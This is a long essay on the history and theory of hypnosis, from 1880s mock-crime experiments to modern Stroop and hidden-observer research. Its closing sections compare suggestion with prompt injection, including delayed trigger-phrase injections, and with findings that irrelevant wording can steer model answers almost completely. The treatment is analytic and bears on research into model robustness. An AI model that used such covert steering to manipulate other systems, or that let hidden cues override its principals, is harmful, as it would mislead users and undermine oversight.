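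Jules Liégeois, a law professor at Nancy, tried to show in 1884 that a hypnotist could make someone commit a crime by suggestion. He staged scenes in which a young woman fired a pistol at her mother and a man gave his aunt a drink containing what he had been told was arsenic. The pistol and the powder were harmless. Liégeois argued that in a real case the law should punish the person who gave the suggestion and acquit the one who carried it out.

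Bernheim was especially worried about false testimony. He told a hypnotised patient, Marie G., that three and a half months earlier she had looked through a keyhole and seen a neighbour rape a child. Three days later, a lawyer acting as a judge questioned her. She gave the time, the names and the details, said she would swear to them, and held to her story even when Bernheim suggested that it might have been a dream. He then hypnotised her again and removed the memory. He planted false memories in other patients without hypnotising them. One man said he had heard about an invented assault when the supposed victim brought him an Easter egg, and pointed to a real egg in his drawer as proof.

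A real trial had prompted these experiments. At Tisza-Eszlár in Hungary, the thirteen-year-old son of a synagogue official had testified that he looked through a keyhole and saw Jews kill a Christian girl for her blood. The accusation was false, and the accused went free. Bernheim suggested that a police commissioner had created the memory by describing such a scene to the terrified child. He admitted that he did not know whether this was true, and that threats might instead have forced the boy to lie.

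Charcot's followers accepted that hypnotised people would act out crimes, but denied that this proved much. His pupil Georges Gilles de la Tourette argued that hypnotised people could resist suggestions, and that they were more likely to become the victims of crime than its instruments. Delboeuf had agreed with the Nancy school about Charcot's stages of hypnosis, but he disagreed with it about crime. He thought that subjects in mock crimes knew, at some level, that the experimenter would not let them kill anyone. Mock crimes could not show whether he was right, because a helpless subject and one who trusted the experimenter would both carry out the act. Later experimenters tried to solve this problem by using acts that looked truly dangerous.

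A popular story offers weak evidence for the critics' view. In the story, a hypnotised woman at the Salpêtrière stabbed and poisoned imaginary victims in front of an audience of magistrates, but had a hysterical fit when some students then told her that she was alone and should undress for a bath. The best-known version comes from the psychologist Pierre Janet, who published it in 1919, decades after the supposed event.

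The argument reached a criminal court in December 1890. In July 1889, Gabrielle Bompard had lured a bailiff named Gouffé to her rooms in Paris, where her lover, Michel Eyraud, killed him. The two disposed of the body in a trunk. Bompard claimed in her defence that Eyraud had controlled her by hypnotic suggestion. Liégeois spoke for hours on her behalf, but he had never examined her and had to argue largely from experiments on other people. The court's medical experts, among them Paul Brouardel, agreed that she was easy to hypnotise but held her responsible for her actions.

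The two schools' positions on guilt were nearly the reverse of what their theories might suggest. Liégeois wanted to place all the blame on the operator, even though the Nancy school explained hypnosis by a normal capacity of the subject. The Paris school considered hypnosis a symptom of disease, but its allies insisted that the subject could still refuse. Neither school's theory of where the mechanism lay established how much control the subject had kept.

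The jury convicted both defendants. Eyraud went to the guillotine, and Bompard received twenty years' hard labour. Some see her lighter sentence as a partial success for the hypnotic defence, but the jury gave no reasons, and Eyraud had done the killing.

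## Laboratory research on control and cooperation in hypnosis

In 1939 the psychologist L. W. Rowland tested whether a hypnotised person can refuse a dangerous order, a question the verdict on Bompard had left open. He asked deeply hypnotised people to pick up a live rattlesnake from a box, behind glass they could not see. Two of them reached for it although he had told them what it was. Two people also threw sulphuric acid at an assistant at his request. He then tried the snake test on 42 people who were not hypnotised, and all but one were frightened and kept away from the box. When P. C. Young repeated the tests in 1952, seven of his eight hypnotised subjects did things they shrank from when awake.

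Orne and Evans (1965), in *Social control in the psychological experiment*, argued that these comparisons were unfair because Rowland and Young had put much more pressure on the hypnotised people than on the others. They repeated Young's procedure at the University of Sydney. Each subject first took harmless things out of a box, including a coin, a lizard and a small tree snake. An assistant in thick gloves then put in a red-bellied black snake, whose bite can kill, and the experimenters silently lowered a sheet of glass in front of it. The subject next watched nitric acid corrode a halfpenny for about a minute, then had to take the coin out with a bare hand and plunge the hand into soapy water. Finally, the subject had to throw the acid in the assistant's face, though by then the experimenters had secretly replaced it with a harmless liquid of the same colour.

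The table gives the number of people who attempted each act.

| Group | Experimenter seemed to expect | Snake | Coin | Acid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six hypnotised people | Compliance | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Six people pretending to be hypnotised | Compliance | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Six people awake | Compliance | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Six other people awake | Refusal | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Five of the hypnotised people, awake the next day | Refusal | 2 | 1 | 2 |

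The harmless lizard upset the sixth hypnotised subject so much that the experimenters gave her no further tasks. Some of their university colleagues also saw the tasks, outside any formal experiment, and refused even to fetch the coin.

Almost everyone who complied said afterwards they had felt safe, because they believed responsible scientists would not let anyone come to harm. They supposed someone had removed the snake's venom, or that the assistant would duck. One thought the assistant was an illusion made with mirrors. Delboeuf had explained the mock crimes of the 1880s in much the same way.

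The experiment leaves open whether hypnosis could make someone commit a real crime. Orne and Evans doubted that any laboratory could test this, since subjects would trust the experimenter whatever he asked. The hypnotised subjects said they had felt more passive and worried less about the consequences than when they were awake.

### People who pretended to be hypnotised

Some subjects only pretended to be hypnotised so that the effect of hypnosis could be separated from the effect of the situation. Orne (1959) had developed this method in *The nature of hypnosis*. One researcher asks some subjects to fool a second researcher, an expert hypnotist, who does not know who is pretending and so treats everyone alike. If these "simulators" behave like the hypnotised subjects, hypnosis is not needed to explain the behaviour.

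Most experts thought nobody could fake hypnosis well enough to deceive them. Orne (1971), in *The simulation of hypnosis*, recalls that he expected to recognise simulators easily, but at first he could not reliably do better than chance. He then watched simulators perform for his colleagues and noted a dozen apparently blatant mistakes. When he was the hypnotist again, he still could not tell simulators from hypnotised subjects.

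Orne was mainly concerned with what he called demand characteristics, the cues from which a subject can work out what the experimenter hopes to find. A volunteer who wants the research to succeed may then produce that result without meaning to deceive anyone. A subject's prior beliefs can have a similar effect. To test this, Orne invented a symptom of hypnosis. Two classes at Boston University heard almost the same lecture and watched the same three people under hypnosis, but in one class all three developed a rigid dominant hand. When volunteers from both classes were later hypnotised, five of the nine who had seen the rigid hand showed it, and none of the other nine did. The experimenter did not know which lecture each volunteer had attended. This was controlled evidence for the kind of learning that Bernheim had suspected in Charcot's patients.

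Orne also repeated a 1951 study in which hypnotised people estimated coins to be larger when they believed they were poor than when they believed they were rich. The original researchers thought that feeling poor had changed how the coins looked. Orne tested seven hypnotised people and eleven simulators, and the two groups gave nearly the same results. Two judges then read interviews with the subjects without seeing their estimates. Twelve subjects had made the coins significantly larger when "poor", and both judges thought that all twelve had recognised this as the expected result.

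Orne also questioned the old claim that hypnosis makes people stronger. He told nine deeply hypnotised people that a table was supporting their outstretched arm, and timed how long they could hold a one-kilogram weight. Soon afterwards, when they were awake, he offered them small sums of money and told them how long other people had managed. Eight held the weight longer than they had under hypnosis, and the ninth did so the next day after more encouragement. Hypnosis may have made them try harder, but it did not enable them to do more than they could awake.

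These findings do not show that hypnotised people are pretending, because some people can fake a response that others really have. When Orne gave both groups painful electric shocks, the simulators flinched less than the hypnotised people. But in interviews about the pain tests, the simulators said they had felt pain and hidden it, while the hypnotised people reported much less discomfort.

Orne found one difference in behaviour that seemed to reflect this difference in experience. While a subject's eyes were closed, Orne's associate moved silently from his chair to a place behind the subject. Orne told the subject to open his eyes and see the associate still sitting in the chair, then asked him to turn round and say who was behind him. Hypnotised people usually reported seeing the same man twice. They were a little confused but not disturbed, and some suggested mirrors as the explanation.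 Of about 30 simulators, only two reported a double image. Most of the others said they could see nobody behind them or did not recognise the man there.

Orne called this tolerance of contradiction "trance logic" and thought it one of the main features of hypnosis. But the simulators had a special reason to avoid contradictions. They told Orne that he had put the associate in the chair, so they had to deny seeing the associate anywhere else. Someone who was vividly imagining the man in the chair, and was not trying to fool anyone, would have no such reason to deny seeing the real one.

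### A role or an altered state

From 1950, the psychologist Theodore Sarbin explained hypnosis as a role. In his theory, the subject plays the part of a hypnotised person as they understand it, perhaps so absorbed that it no longer feels like acting. Theodore Barber explained hypnotic behaviour by people's attitudes, motivation and expectations. He and his colleagues showed that people could match many supposed feats of hypnosis if someone simply encouraged them to try hard and to imagine what the suggestions described.

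Orne and Ernest Hilgard, a psychologist at Stanford University, agreed that all these influences matter. But they held that deep hypnosis also involves an altered state, in which a person can experience distortions of perception and memory as real. Supporters of such "state" theories accept that people cooperate with a hypnotist but deny that cooperation fully explains hypnosis.

Evans and Orne (1971), in *The disappearing hypnotist*, looked for a situation in which the theories make different predictions. If hypnosis is a part someone plays for the hypnotist, it should stop when the hypnotist disappears. If it is an altered state, the person should need some time to come out of it.

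A recorded voice told the subjects that one arm was stuck to the chair and that they were at a concert, tapping a foot to the music. Mid-sentence, the tape slurred to a halt, all the lights went out and the recording machines stopped. The medical student in charge tried the switch, muttered about the fuse and hurried out. The experimenters then watched for 40 minutes through a silk-screen painting that covered a hole in the wall.

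Five of the six simulators opened their eyes within seconds of the door closing and remained alert. When they heard the student coming back, they put the "stuck" arm in place and resumed tapping. The six hypnotised people came out of hypnosis slowly. On average, they stopped tapping after 10.7 minutes, opened their eyes after 16.5 and moved the stuck arm after 19.2. They later said they had gradually felt that something was wrong and had found it hard to rouse themselves.

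An earlier version failed because the overhead light stayed on and one machine kept humming. Five of its six simulators suspected a trick and kept up the act for the full half hour. The hypnotised people behaved much as they did in the later version, so they apparently took less notice of such clues than the simulators did.

The result counts against the idea that deeply hypnotised people consciously perform for an audience. It is weaker evidence against Sarbin, who, as Evans and Orne acknowledge, allowed that people may take on a role unconsciously. Anyone absorbed in a pleasant daydream might also take several minutes to respond to a power cut. In a 1941 study, a hypnotist left abruptly, giving an appointment as the excuse. Hypnotised subjects stayed in the room for about 28 minutes on average, compared with about 20 for subjects who had only relaxed. The difference was not clearly significant,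 and nobody checked whether the subjects believed the excuse.

Acts that people perform after hypnosis depend more clearly on the situation. The Skeptic's *From the archives* describes an experiment in which 13 people received a posthypnotic suggestion (one that takes effect after the session) to scratch an ear whenever they heard the word "psychology". All of them did so. The hypnotist then gave the impression that the experiment was over and used the word while chatting to a colleague, and nine did not respond. When he hinted that the experiment was still going on, seven of the nine began scratching again. If the word alone had triggered the scratching, all 13 should have scratched during the chat too.

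### The hidden observer

Hilgard developed the best-known modern state theory in the 1970s. He held that the mind has several systems of control, which normally work under a central system that plans and monitors. In hypnosis, a barrier like amnesia separates part of this central system from the rest. Because of this separation, called dissociation, one part may register a pain or carry out a movement while the part that speaks for the person is unaware of it.

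Hilgard's main evidence came from experiments on pain. A textbook from Macmillan shows a hypnotised woman with her arm in an ice bath. She gave no sign of pain, but when Hilgard asked her to press a key if some part of her felt it, she did. In other experiments, he told hypnotised people that when he put a hand on their shoulder, a part of them that knew everything they were experiencing would be able to speak. They said they felt no pain, but this part, which Hilgard called the "hidden observer", gave ratings that showed a good deal of it. He took its reports as evidence that the pain had reached the mind but not the person's ordinary awareness.

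Nicholas Spanos, a Canadian psychologist, thought that Hilgard's instructions had created the hidden observer, because Hilgard had told people that a part of them knew more than they did. In 1980 Spanos and Hewitt told some highly responsive people, as Hilgard had, that the hidden part would be more aware of the pain, and told others that it would be less aware. When reporting as the hidden part, the first group described more pain than they had openly, and the second group described less.

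Green, Page, Handley and Rasekhy later ran a similar experiment with simulators as well as hypnotised people. *The hidden observer a straw horse undeservedly flogged*, a reply to them, argues that wording always affects what hypnotised people do and experience, because that is the nature of hypnosis. Sensitivity to instructions therefore does not prove that the hidden observer is an artefact. The reply also points out that hypnotised people and simulators in the new experiment responded very differently to the "less aware" instruction, so the instruction alone did not determine the answer.

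This is a good reply to the charge that subjects were just saying what the experimenter wanted. But Hilgard treated the hidden observer's reports as a more accurate measure of how much pain had registered, and even sincere reports cannot settle that when they change with the question. Subjects might have felt pain all along, or they might have turned their attention to it only when he asked.

### Expectation and unrecognised intentions

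Spanos thought people produce hypnotic experiences by ordinary means. A person who hears that her arm is getting lighter might imagine a balloon tied to her wrist, attend to every sensation of lightness and interpret the movement as something that happens to her. She may be sincere when she says that the arm rose by itself.

Irving Kirsch, an American psychologist who also studied placebos, explained hypnotic responses mainly by expectation. According to his response expectancy theory, people who expect an involuntary reaction, such as a headache fading, tend to have that reaction. A sugar pill works because the patient believes it is medicine. A hypnotist can create a similar expectation without a pill or deception.

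McGlashan, Evans and Orne measured how much pain people could stand after hypnosis and after a placebo. They concluded that hypnosis relieves pain partly because patients believe in it, as with any treatment, and partly through a change in perception that occurs only in deep hypnosis. If so, expectation cannot be the whole explanation. A defender of Kirsch could answer that highly responsive people may expect more relief from hypnosis than from a pill, so the experiment would have to show that they expected equal relief from both.

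Kirsch and Steven Jay Lynn later extended the idea to action. *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* explains that, in their response set theory, all behaviour is unintentional and the usual feeling of control is an illusion that comes afterwards. On this view, a hypnotised person who does not know how she made her arm rise is like someone who solves a mathematical puzzle without knowing how the answer came to her.

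The cold control theory, which Zoltan Dienes and Josef Perner proposed in 2007, says almost the opposite. On this theory, the subject does intend the act but is unaware of intending it. It builds on the philosophical view that a mental state is conscious only when the person has a further thought about being in that state. *Strategies that reduce Stroop interference* gives the example of someone who responds to a suggestion to hear a mosquito:

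- She forms an intention to imagine a buzzing mosquito.
- Normally she would also have the thought that she is intending to imagine it, and so would know that the sound was her own work.
- In hypnosis she does not have this second thought, or has a false one, so the buzzing seems to come from outside.

The control is "cold" because it lacks the thought that would make it conscious. Hilgard also allowed for control outside awareness, but explained it by a division within the mind. Dienes and Perner assume only that the person is mistaken about what she is doing.

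If cold control theory is right, anything that makes people worse at noticing their own intentions should make them more responsive to suggestion. In 2013 Dienes and Hutton used magnetic pulses to disrupt a region at the front of the brain that seems to support awareness of intentions. People then rated their responses to suggestions as slightly stronger. The finding fits the theory, but the region has many other functions, including the control of attention, so other theories could also explain the result.

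### Why a response can feel involuntary

A hypnotic response, such as raising an arm, is unusual because the person feels it happening without any effort. *Hypnotic involuntariness and the classic suggestion effect* (Polito and Arbige, 2024) traces the term "classic suggestion effect" to André Weitzenhoffer, who in 1974 treated this loss of the feeling of control as the defining feature of a genuine response. People can also lose the feeling of control when they respond to suggestions without hypnosis.

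A process is automatic if the right stimulus sets it off whether or not the person wants it to, and if it needs little attention. Lynn and colleagues argued in 1990 that hypnotic responses meet neither condition, because a suggestion does not inevitably produce its effect and responding to it seems to use up mental resources. Orne had likewise observed that a subject who decides before the session not to follow a particular suggestion can resist it, even though people in deep hypnosis usually say that they could not.

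A person's feeling that an action is involuntary does not show how the brain produced it, because the feeling can be mistaken. People using a Ouija board, for example, often insist that they are not moving the pointer, although their own hands push it.

Some evidence points to a real change in control. Polito and Arbige cite King and Council, who found in 1998 that some people could perform hypnotic responses with little intentional control. They also cite an experiment by Polito and colleagues in which certain hypnotic suggestions led people to withhold correct answers to quiz questions, which people normally give almost automatically. These results fit dissociated control theory, which Erik Woody and Kenneth Bowers proposed in 1994. The theory holds that hypnosis weakens the central system's control over actions, so that a suggestion can trigger a response more directly. If the theory is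 right, the feeling of involuntariness is sometimes accurate.

### Suggestion and the Stroop task

The Stroop task has become a standard test of whether a suggestion can affect an automatic process. A person sees colour words in coloured ink and must name the ink. If the word "RED" appears in blue, the correct answer is "blue", but skilled readers find it hard not to read the word. They answer more slowly and make more mistakes. Researchers measure this interference by subtraction:

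interference = average time for mismatched words − average time for neutral words

If someone takes 900 milliseconds to name the ink colour of words that spell a different colour, and 780 milliseconds for words unrelated to colour, the interference is 120 milliseconds. Practice and effort reduce it, but simply deciding not to read rarely eliminates it.

In 2002 Amir Raz and colleagues tested 16 people who were highly responsive to hypnotic suggestion and 16 who were much less responsive. They used the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word and are slower when the word spells a different colour. Both groups received a posthypnotic suggestion that during the task the words would look like meaningless symbols from a foreign language they did not know, and that they would see only the colour of the ink. The suggestion removed the interference from the words' meaning in the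 highly responsive group but made no significant difference in the other. In a brain-scanning study three years later, it also reduced activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region that becomes more active when possible responses conflict.

Later studies repeatedly found less interference, though it often fell by about half instead of disappearing. People might have blurred their vision to avoid reading, so Raz's group tested people after giving them eye drops that prevented them from changing focus, and the suggestion still worked.

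It is less clear that the suggestion stops people from reading. In 2012 Augustinova and Ferrand used words such as "sky", which are associated with a colour but do not name one. The suggestion reduced the interference from ordinary colour words but not from these associated words. People must still have taken in the meaning of "sky", because it slowed them down. The suggestion may therefore help them choose between competing answers after they have read the word.

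In 2006 Raz and colleagues reported that highly responsive people showed the same kind of reduction when they received the suggestion without being hypnotised first. The result depended much more on their responsiveness and the content of the suggestion than on the hypnotic induction.

### Differences between people

A hypnotist usually starts with an induction, asking the person to relax and listen closely. In 1999 Wayne Braffman and Irving Kirsch found that the induction increased people's responses to suggestions only a little on average, though it is often thought to be the source of hypnotic power. They gave people the same suggestions with and without an induction. Those who responded strongly after an induction were mostly those who had responded strongly without one, and some people responded less after it than before.

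Differences between people are much larger. Researchers at Stanford developed the standard tests in the late 1950s. A hypnotist gives an induction and then about a dozen suggestions, from feeling a hand grow heavy to hearing a voice that is not there. The score is the number of suggestions the person responds to. About 10 to 15 per cent of people respond to most of them, and a similar share respond to very few. Evans and Orne chose their subjects from the top and bottom 5 per cent, so their findings about deep hypnosis do not apply to most people.

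These scores are about as stable as many personality traits. When Piccione, Hilgard and Zimbardo retested 50 former Stanford students after 25 years, the old and new scores had a correlation of 0.71. The scores also appear to be partly heritable. A hypnotist's skill and the subject's trust make some difference, but no known technique turns most unresponsive people into highly responsive ones. Faerman and colleagues (2024) slightly raised scores in people with chronic pain by stimulating the brain magnetically, but the increase disappeared within an hour.

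Dienes, Peter Lush and their colleagues think hypnosis tests measure a more general ability they call phenomenological control. People with this ability can change their experience to suit what a situation seems to call for, without recognising that they are doing so on purpose. To measure it without the associations of the word "hypnosis", the researchers removed the induction and every mention of hypnosis from an existing hypnosis scale, but kept the suggestions.

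If the ability is general, it should also affect experiments that are not presented as hypnosis. In the rubber hand illusion, a person watches someone stroke a rubber hand while feeling matching strokes on her own hidden hand, and may begin to feel that the rubber hand is hers. In 2020 Lush and colleagues reported that people who scored higher for hypnotic responsiveness reported a stronger illusion. They suggested that participants may produce the experience because they can tell that the experimenter expects it, which would extend Orne's worry about demand characteristics from behaviour to experience. But Slater and Ehrsson reanalysed the data in 2022 and found that the timing of the strokes mattered far more than responsiveness, so the illusion seems to depend mainly on how the brain combines sight and touch.

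### What remains in dispute

Researchers on both sides now accept that responsive people have the experiences they describe. *Hypnosis*, an overview of the modern research, states that no serious researcher still doubts this. Most also accept that suggestions can work without an induction, and that the response depends in large part on the subject's own abilities and beliefs. Few would now defend the view, held by Barber's opponents in the 1950s, that hypnosis gave people powers they otherwise lacked.

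Researchers still disagree about whether deep hypnosis is a special state. *Brain Functional Correlates of Resting Hypnosis and Hypnotizability*, a review of brain-imaging studies, reports that an induction changes brain activity, mainly in frontal regions and the thalamus, even when no suggestion follows. But relaxing or concentrating also changes brain activity, and supporters of a special state would have to show that the change explains why people then respond to suggestions. The small effect of the induction in Braffman and Kirsch's experiment makes that harder to show.

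Part of the disagreement is about words. In Cosmic Pancakes' *John F Kihlstrom Interview (Part 2)*, the psychologist John Kihlstrom counts changes in memory, or in whether an action feels voluntary, as alterations in consciousness. Spanos could have agreed that these changes occur and still denied that a separate state caused them.

The question of intention is easier to test. If cold control theory is right, people should be able to do deliberately whatever they can do in response to a suggestion, although it will feel different. One clear case of a person who could do something under suggestion but not on purpose, with equal motivation, would refute the theory. Suggestion can reduce Stroop interference, but people can also reduce it deliberately, by looking slightly away from the word or letting it blur. The Stroop results looked like a counterexample at first, but nobody has yet shown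 that suggestion reduces the interference more than responsive people's best deliberate efforts can.

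## How far the comparison with hypnosis holds

*Automatic minds* (Riva, Wiederhold and Mantovani, 2025), which also discusses the Stroop task, directly compares hypnotised people with language models and argues that they are alike in three ways. Both respond automatically, by completing patterns instead of deliberating. Both monitor their own output poorly, so a hypnotised person may confidently report a false memory and a model may confidently state an invented fact. Both depend heavily on immediate cues, so a hypnotist's suggestion or a user's prompt can override what the person or the model knows.

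To explain these likenesses, Riva and colleagues use Norman and Shallice's theory of how people control their actions. In that theory, routine habits compete and the strongest one wins without deliberation, as when an experienced driver changes gear. A separate supervisory system intervenes when a situation is new or difficult. Riva and colleagues think that hypnosis weakens the supervisory system and leaves the habits intact. In their view, a language model has only the equivalent of the habits, and the user's prompt acts as a temporary external supervisor.

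This account combines the two views of prompts. The prompt triggers learned patterns, as in the activation view, but it also supplies control that the model lacks, as in the outside-instruction view.

### Automatic responses

Riva and colleagues cite a 1992 study in which hypnosis increased Stroop interference, as if people found it harder to stop themselves reading the words. Egner, Jamieson and Gruzelier (2005), in *Hypnosis decouples cognitive control from conflict monitoring processes of the frontal lobe*, describe similar studies in which highly responsive people made more mistakes on the task after a hypnotic induction that contained no suggestion about the words. But when a hypnotist suggests that the words will look like meaningless symbols, interference usually falls. The effect on reading therefore depends on what the hypnotist suggests, and hypnosis does not simply make people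 act more automatically.

Even the fall in interference is uncertain. *Effect of hypnotic suggestion on cognition and craving in smokers* reports no reduction in interference among highly responsive people, although the suggestion did reduce their craving for cigarettes. One possible reason is that the smokers expected hypnosis to help with smoking but not with a computer task.

Riva and colleagues also use cold control theory to support their claim about automatic responses, but on that theory people intend their hypnotic responses without being aware of it. Palfi, Parris and colleagues tested this in *Can unconscious intentions be more effective than conscious intentions?* They gave highly responsive people the usual suggestion that the words would look meaningless, and on other trials asked them to imagine that the words were meaningless. People expected both methods to work equally well.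 They felt more in control when they were imagining, and the effect of the suggestion felt more like something they saw.

Both methods reduced interference by about the same amount. A response that feels automatic can therefore be one the person could also produce on purpose. But an earlier pilot with 33 people found moderate evidence against cold control theory, so the question may still be open. Some evidence also supports Riva and colleagues. In *Using Hypnotic Suggestion to Model Loss of Control and Awareness of Movements*, people who lost the feeling of controlling their hand showed weaker connections between a brain area involved in voluntary movement and the areas that carry out movements.

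Language models are automatic in a much simpler sense, because they compute each token by a fixed calculation. Riva and colleagues infer that even step-by-step reasoning is automatic, since a model produces each step in the same way. But the neurons of the supervisory system in Norman and Shallice's theory also follow fixed physical processes. Whether a system deliberates depends on what its steps achieve together, such as whether a later step can correct an earlier one.

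Riva and colleagues describe step-by-step reasoning as a structure that users impose from outside by asking for it. This was largely true of the older technique they discuss, in which a user tells a model to think step by step. Developers now train reasoning models to work through a problem before answering, without being asked. These models' reasoning can still be mistaken or misleading, but it is a learned disposition rather than a structure imposed by the user.

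### Noticing and correcting

The claim about poor self-monitoring relies partly on brain imaging. Egner and colleagues scanned 22 people, half of them highly responsive to hypnosis and half unresponsive, while they did the Stroop task with and without a hypnotic induction. The researchers looked at the anterior cingulate cortex, which registers conflicting responses, and the lateral frontal cortex, which helps resolve the conflict.

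Under hypnosis, the highly responsive people showed more conflict-related activity in the anterior cingulate. Activity in the lateral frontal cortex did not change, but electrical recordings suggested that the middle and left side of the front of the brain were less well coordinated with each other. Egner and colleagues concluded that hypnosis separates the detection of a conflict from the control needed to resolve it.

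Riva and colleagues cite this study as evidence that hypnosis suppresses monitoring, though they acknowledge that activity in the anterior cingulate sometimes rises. They also cite Cojan (2009). *The brain under self-control* compared hypnotic paralysis of the left hand with pretended paralysis and the normal state. Under hypnosis, the brain still prepared to move the "paralysed" hand, and a region involved in imagery and self-awareness became more active. Cojan concluded that hypnosis may enhance self-monitoring, nearly the opposite of what Riva and colleagues take from the study.

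Other imaging results are mixed. One study collected in *Brain Functional Correlates of Resting Hypnosis and Hypnotizability* links deeper hypnosis to lower activity in part of the anterior cingulate, while another links a stronger feeling of automaticity to higher activity in a nearby area.

Riva and colleagues are also inconsistent about language models. In their introduction, they write that models have no equivalent of a supervisory system. Later they accept that models have some ability to monitor themselves, but describe it as "often implicit and poorly calibrated". In an article for 360info, Riva compares this fragile ability to Hilgard's hidden observer.

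The later description better fits the experiments with inserted text, because some models could partly recognise words that were not their own and others barely could. Newer models may be better at this.

The same experiments suggest a closer similarity than the one Riva and colleagues propose. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes disowned the inserted beginning of a reply but still kept to the preference stated there. Like Egner and colleagues' highly responsive subjects, it could apparently notice a problem without correcting it. The mechanisms may have nothing in common, but in both cases we should ask separately whether a system notices something wrong and whether noticing changes what it does.

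### Suggestions and injected commands

Riva and colleagues argue that in both hypnotic suggestion and prompt injection, a few words take over the immediate context and lead to behaviour that is coherent but contrary to earlier goals. They extend the comparison to delayed effects. A posthypnotic suggestion has no effect until its cue appears, and an attacker can similarly write an injection that takes effect only when a certain phrase appears.

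This comparison exaggerates the hypnotist's control. Medical Xpress (2023), reporting on work by the psychologist Devin Terhune and colleagues, lists as a myth the belief that hypnotised people cannot resist suggestions. Riva and colleagues write that suggestions can override a person's moral goals, but in Orne and Evans's experiment with acid, people who were awake or pretending to be hypnotised were as willing to throw it as those who were hypnotised. Posthypnotic cues are also less reliable than the comparison implies, since most people who scratched their ears when they heard the word "psychology" stopped doing so when they thought the experiment was over.

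The induction doesn't give the hypnotist much more control either. Lynn, Kirsch and colleagues (2020) report in *Myths and Misconceptions About Hypnosis and Suggestion* that when an induction helps at all, people typically respond to one and a half or two more suggestions out of twelve.

A hypnotist also has the subject's permission, unlike someone who writes a prompt injection. The hypnotist resembles a user who openly asks a chatbot to play a ship's surgeon. Someone who hides a command on a web page is more like a stranger who imitates the hypnotist's voice to give an instruction.

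Riva and colleagues also exaggerate models' dependence on the prompt. They write that a model constructs meaning entirely from the text it receives and lacks stable knowledge independent of context. But a model can translate a sentence into French when the prompt contains no French, and further training made Flan-PaLM less likely to follow reversed labels. Models depend on immediate cues, but their training determines which cues affect them and how much.

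### Irrelevant words that add up

In *Model Hypnosis* (August 2026), Boix-Adsera and Tessler found a much stranger dependence on cues. They examined prompt details that neither told a model which answer to give nor provided evidence for one: the animals in a list, the wording of a story about a walk in the woods, the position of typing errors in that story, and technical data of the kind that software attaches to a request. A question with two possible answers followed. The model had to choose between the numbers 5 and 7, say whether it is right to cause one harm to prevent five greater harms, or say whether it was conscious.

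Each detail usually had a small effect, and the effects roughly added up in log-odds:

log-odds ≈ β₀ + β₁(s₁) + β₂(s₂) + … + β_L(s_L)

Here β₀ is the starting value, s₁ is the item or wording in the first of L places, and β₁(s₁) is how much s₁ raises or lowers the log-odds of one answer. Boix-Adsera and Tessler fitted this equation to 16 models answering without separate reasoning. On prompts not used in the fitting, it explained about 75 per cent of the variation in log-odds in the median case, and between about 30 and 99 per cent across all cases.

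In the most striking example, Qwen3-8B read six sentences about the walk and then the question about harm. With the original wording, it gave "no" a probability of 94 per cent. With a paraphrase of each sentence, it gave "yes" a probability of 99.93 per cent. These paraphrases raised the log-odds of "yes" from about −2.8 to 7.3, an average of about 1.7 per sentence. On average, each paraphrase multiplied the odds by about five, and the six together multiplied them by more than 20,000. A different set of paraphrases reduced the probability of "yes" to almost zero.

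The effects were not perfectly additive. In a closer study of one Qwen model, the separate effects of ten animals accounted for 87 per cent of the variation, and interactions between pairs accounted for most of the rest. In the previous experiments on examples and steering, the equation for personas also added effects in log-odds, but the examples showed the model which answers to give.

Models that reason before answering were also susceptible. In 100 trials with each list, Claude Sonnet 5 never said it was conscious after one list of ten animals and always said so after another. When only the typing errors were changed, GPT-5.6 Terra's probability of answering "yes" to the question about harm rose from 31 to 87 per cent. Boix-Adsera and Tessler chose these cases because the models' answers had varied in earlier trials. If a model almost always gives the same answer, even a large change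 in log-odds may not change that answer.

The results also come only from questions that allowed two answers. They do not show that irrelevant wording could make an agent send a file of passwords or change how it behaves over a long task. Some of the supposedly irrelevant details may also have been relevant. When the model had to choose between 5 and 7, a technical field containing the number 5 sometimes produced much of the effect. One model was more willing to approve of causing harm after a list that included a wasp, a viper and a hornet than after one that included a penguin and a red panda.

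Boix-Adsera and Tessler suggest that different models may have learned the same weak associations between many of the details and an answer. In support, they found that prompts which pushed one model towards an answer usually pushed others the same way, especially models from the same family. The animal lists transferred best. It is harder to see how the position of a typing error could be associated with an answer about ethics.

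### Control without an instruction

At first, *Model Hypnosis* seems to be strong evidence for the activation view. Nobody told Qwen what to answer, and the story gave it no reason to change its answer. The wording apparently activated many small biases in the weights. The additive equation also avoids the charge of circularity, because it predicts a model's answers to combinations not used to estimate the biases.

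But most people want to know about dispositions that reveal more about a model than these biases do. If a persona changes a model's answer to a moral question, we may be able to predict how it will answer other moral questions. A bias towards "yes" after one description of a path and not another tells us very little about the model's values or character, even though the activation view explains well how the response came about.

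Whoever chose the words controlled the answer, often almost completely, and a defender of the outside-instruction view can cite this. But it would be odd to call those words an instruction, because they did not work through their meaning. The paraphrases meant nearly the same as the original sentences but had the opposite effect.

The control also depends on what the author knows. If a novelist happened to write the same six sentences and someone pasted them above the same question, Qwen would be just as likely to answer "yes", but the novelist would not have controlled it. The person who selected the sentences for their effect did control it, as a researcher does by adding a direction to a model's activations.

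This kind of control would be hard to prevent by ranking instructions according to who gave them. If a web page contains no instruction, the model has nothing to refuse and may properly take the page's contents into account. Boix-Adsera and Tessler suggest rewording text at random or averaging a model's answers over several paraphrases. But when they reworded the text around a list of animals in a preliminary test, the effects of the animals hardly changed.

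### Why the name fits loosely

Boix-Adsera and Tessler chose the name because a few carefully chosen words also seem to have a surprisingly strong effect in hypnosis. They see some resemblance to the methods of the psychiatrist Milton Erickson, who layered subtle and ambiguous suggestions. They also compare their results to nudges, small changes to people's surroundings that predictably influence their choices.

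A nudge seems a better comparison than hypnosis. An ordinary hypnotic suggestion openly states what should happen. *Hypnosis* gives the example "you will experience no sensation in your arm". In a brain-imaging study described by The Psychologist, the hypnotist began with images of a weak and heavy hand, then told people directly that the hand was paralysed. The subject understands the suggestion, and the response usually depends on that understanding.

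Qwen's answer changed even though nothing in the story indicated which answer anyone wanted. In this respect, the effect is closer to the hidden influence that Mesmer claimed than to the effects of belief that the French commissioners found.

### Differences that remain

Riva and colleagues acknowledge limits to their comparison. A person has a body, emotions and a lifetime of memories, and learns continuously from the world, while a model learns from a fixed collection of text. They also state that a model has no consciousness, but the comparison of behaviour does not depend on this. Four other differences affect what we can conclude.

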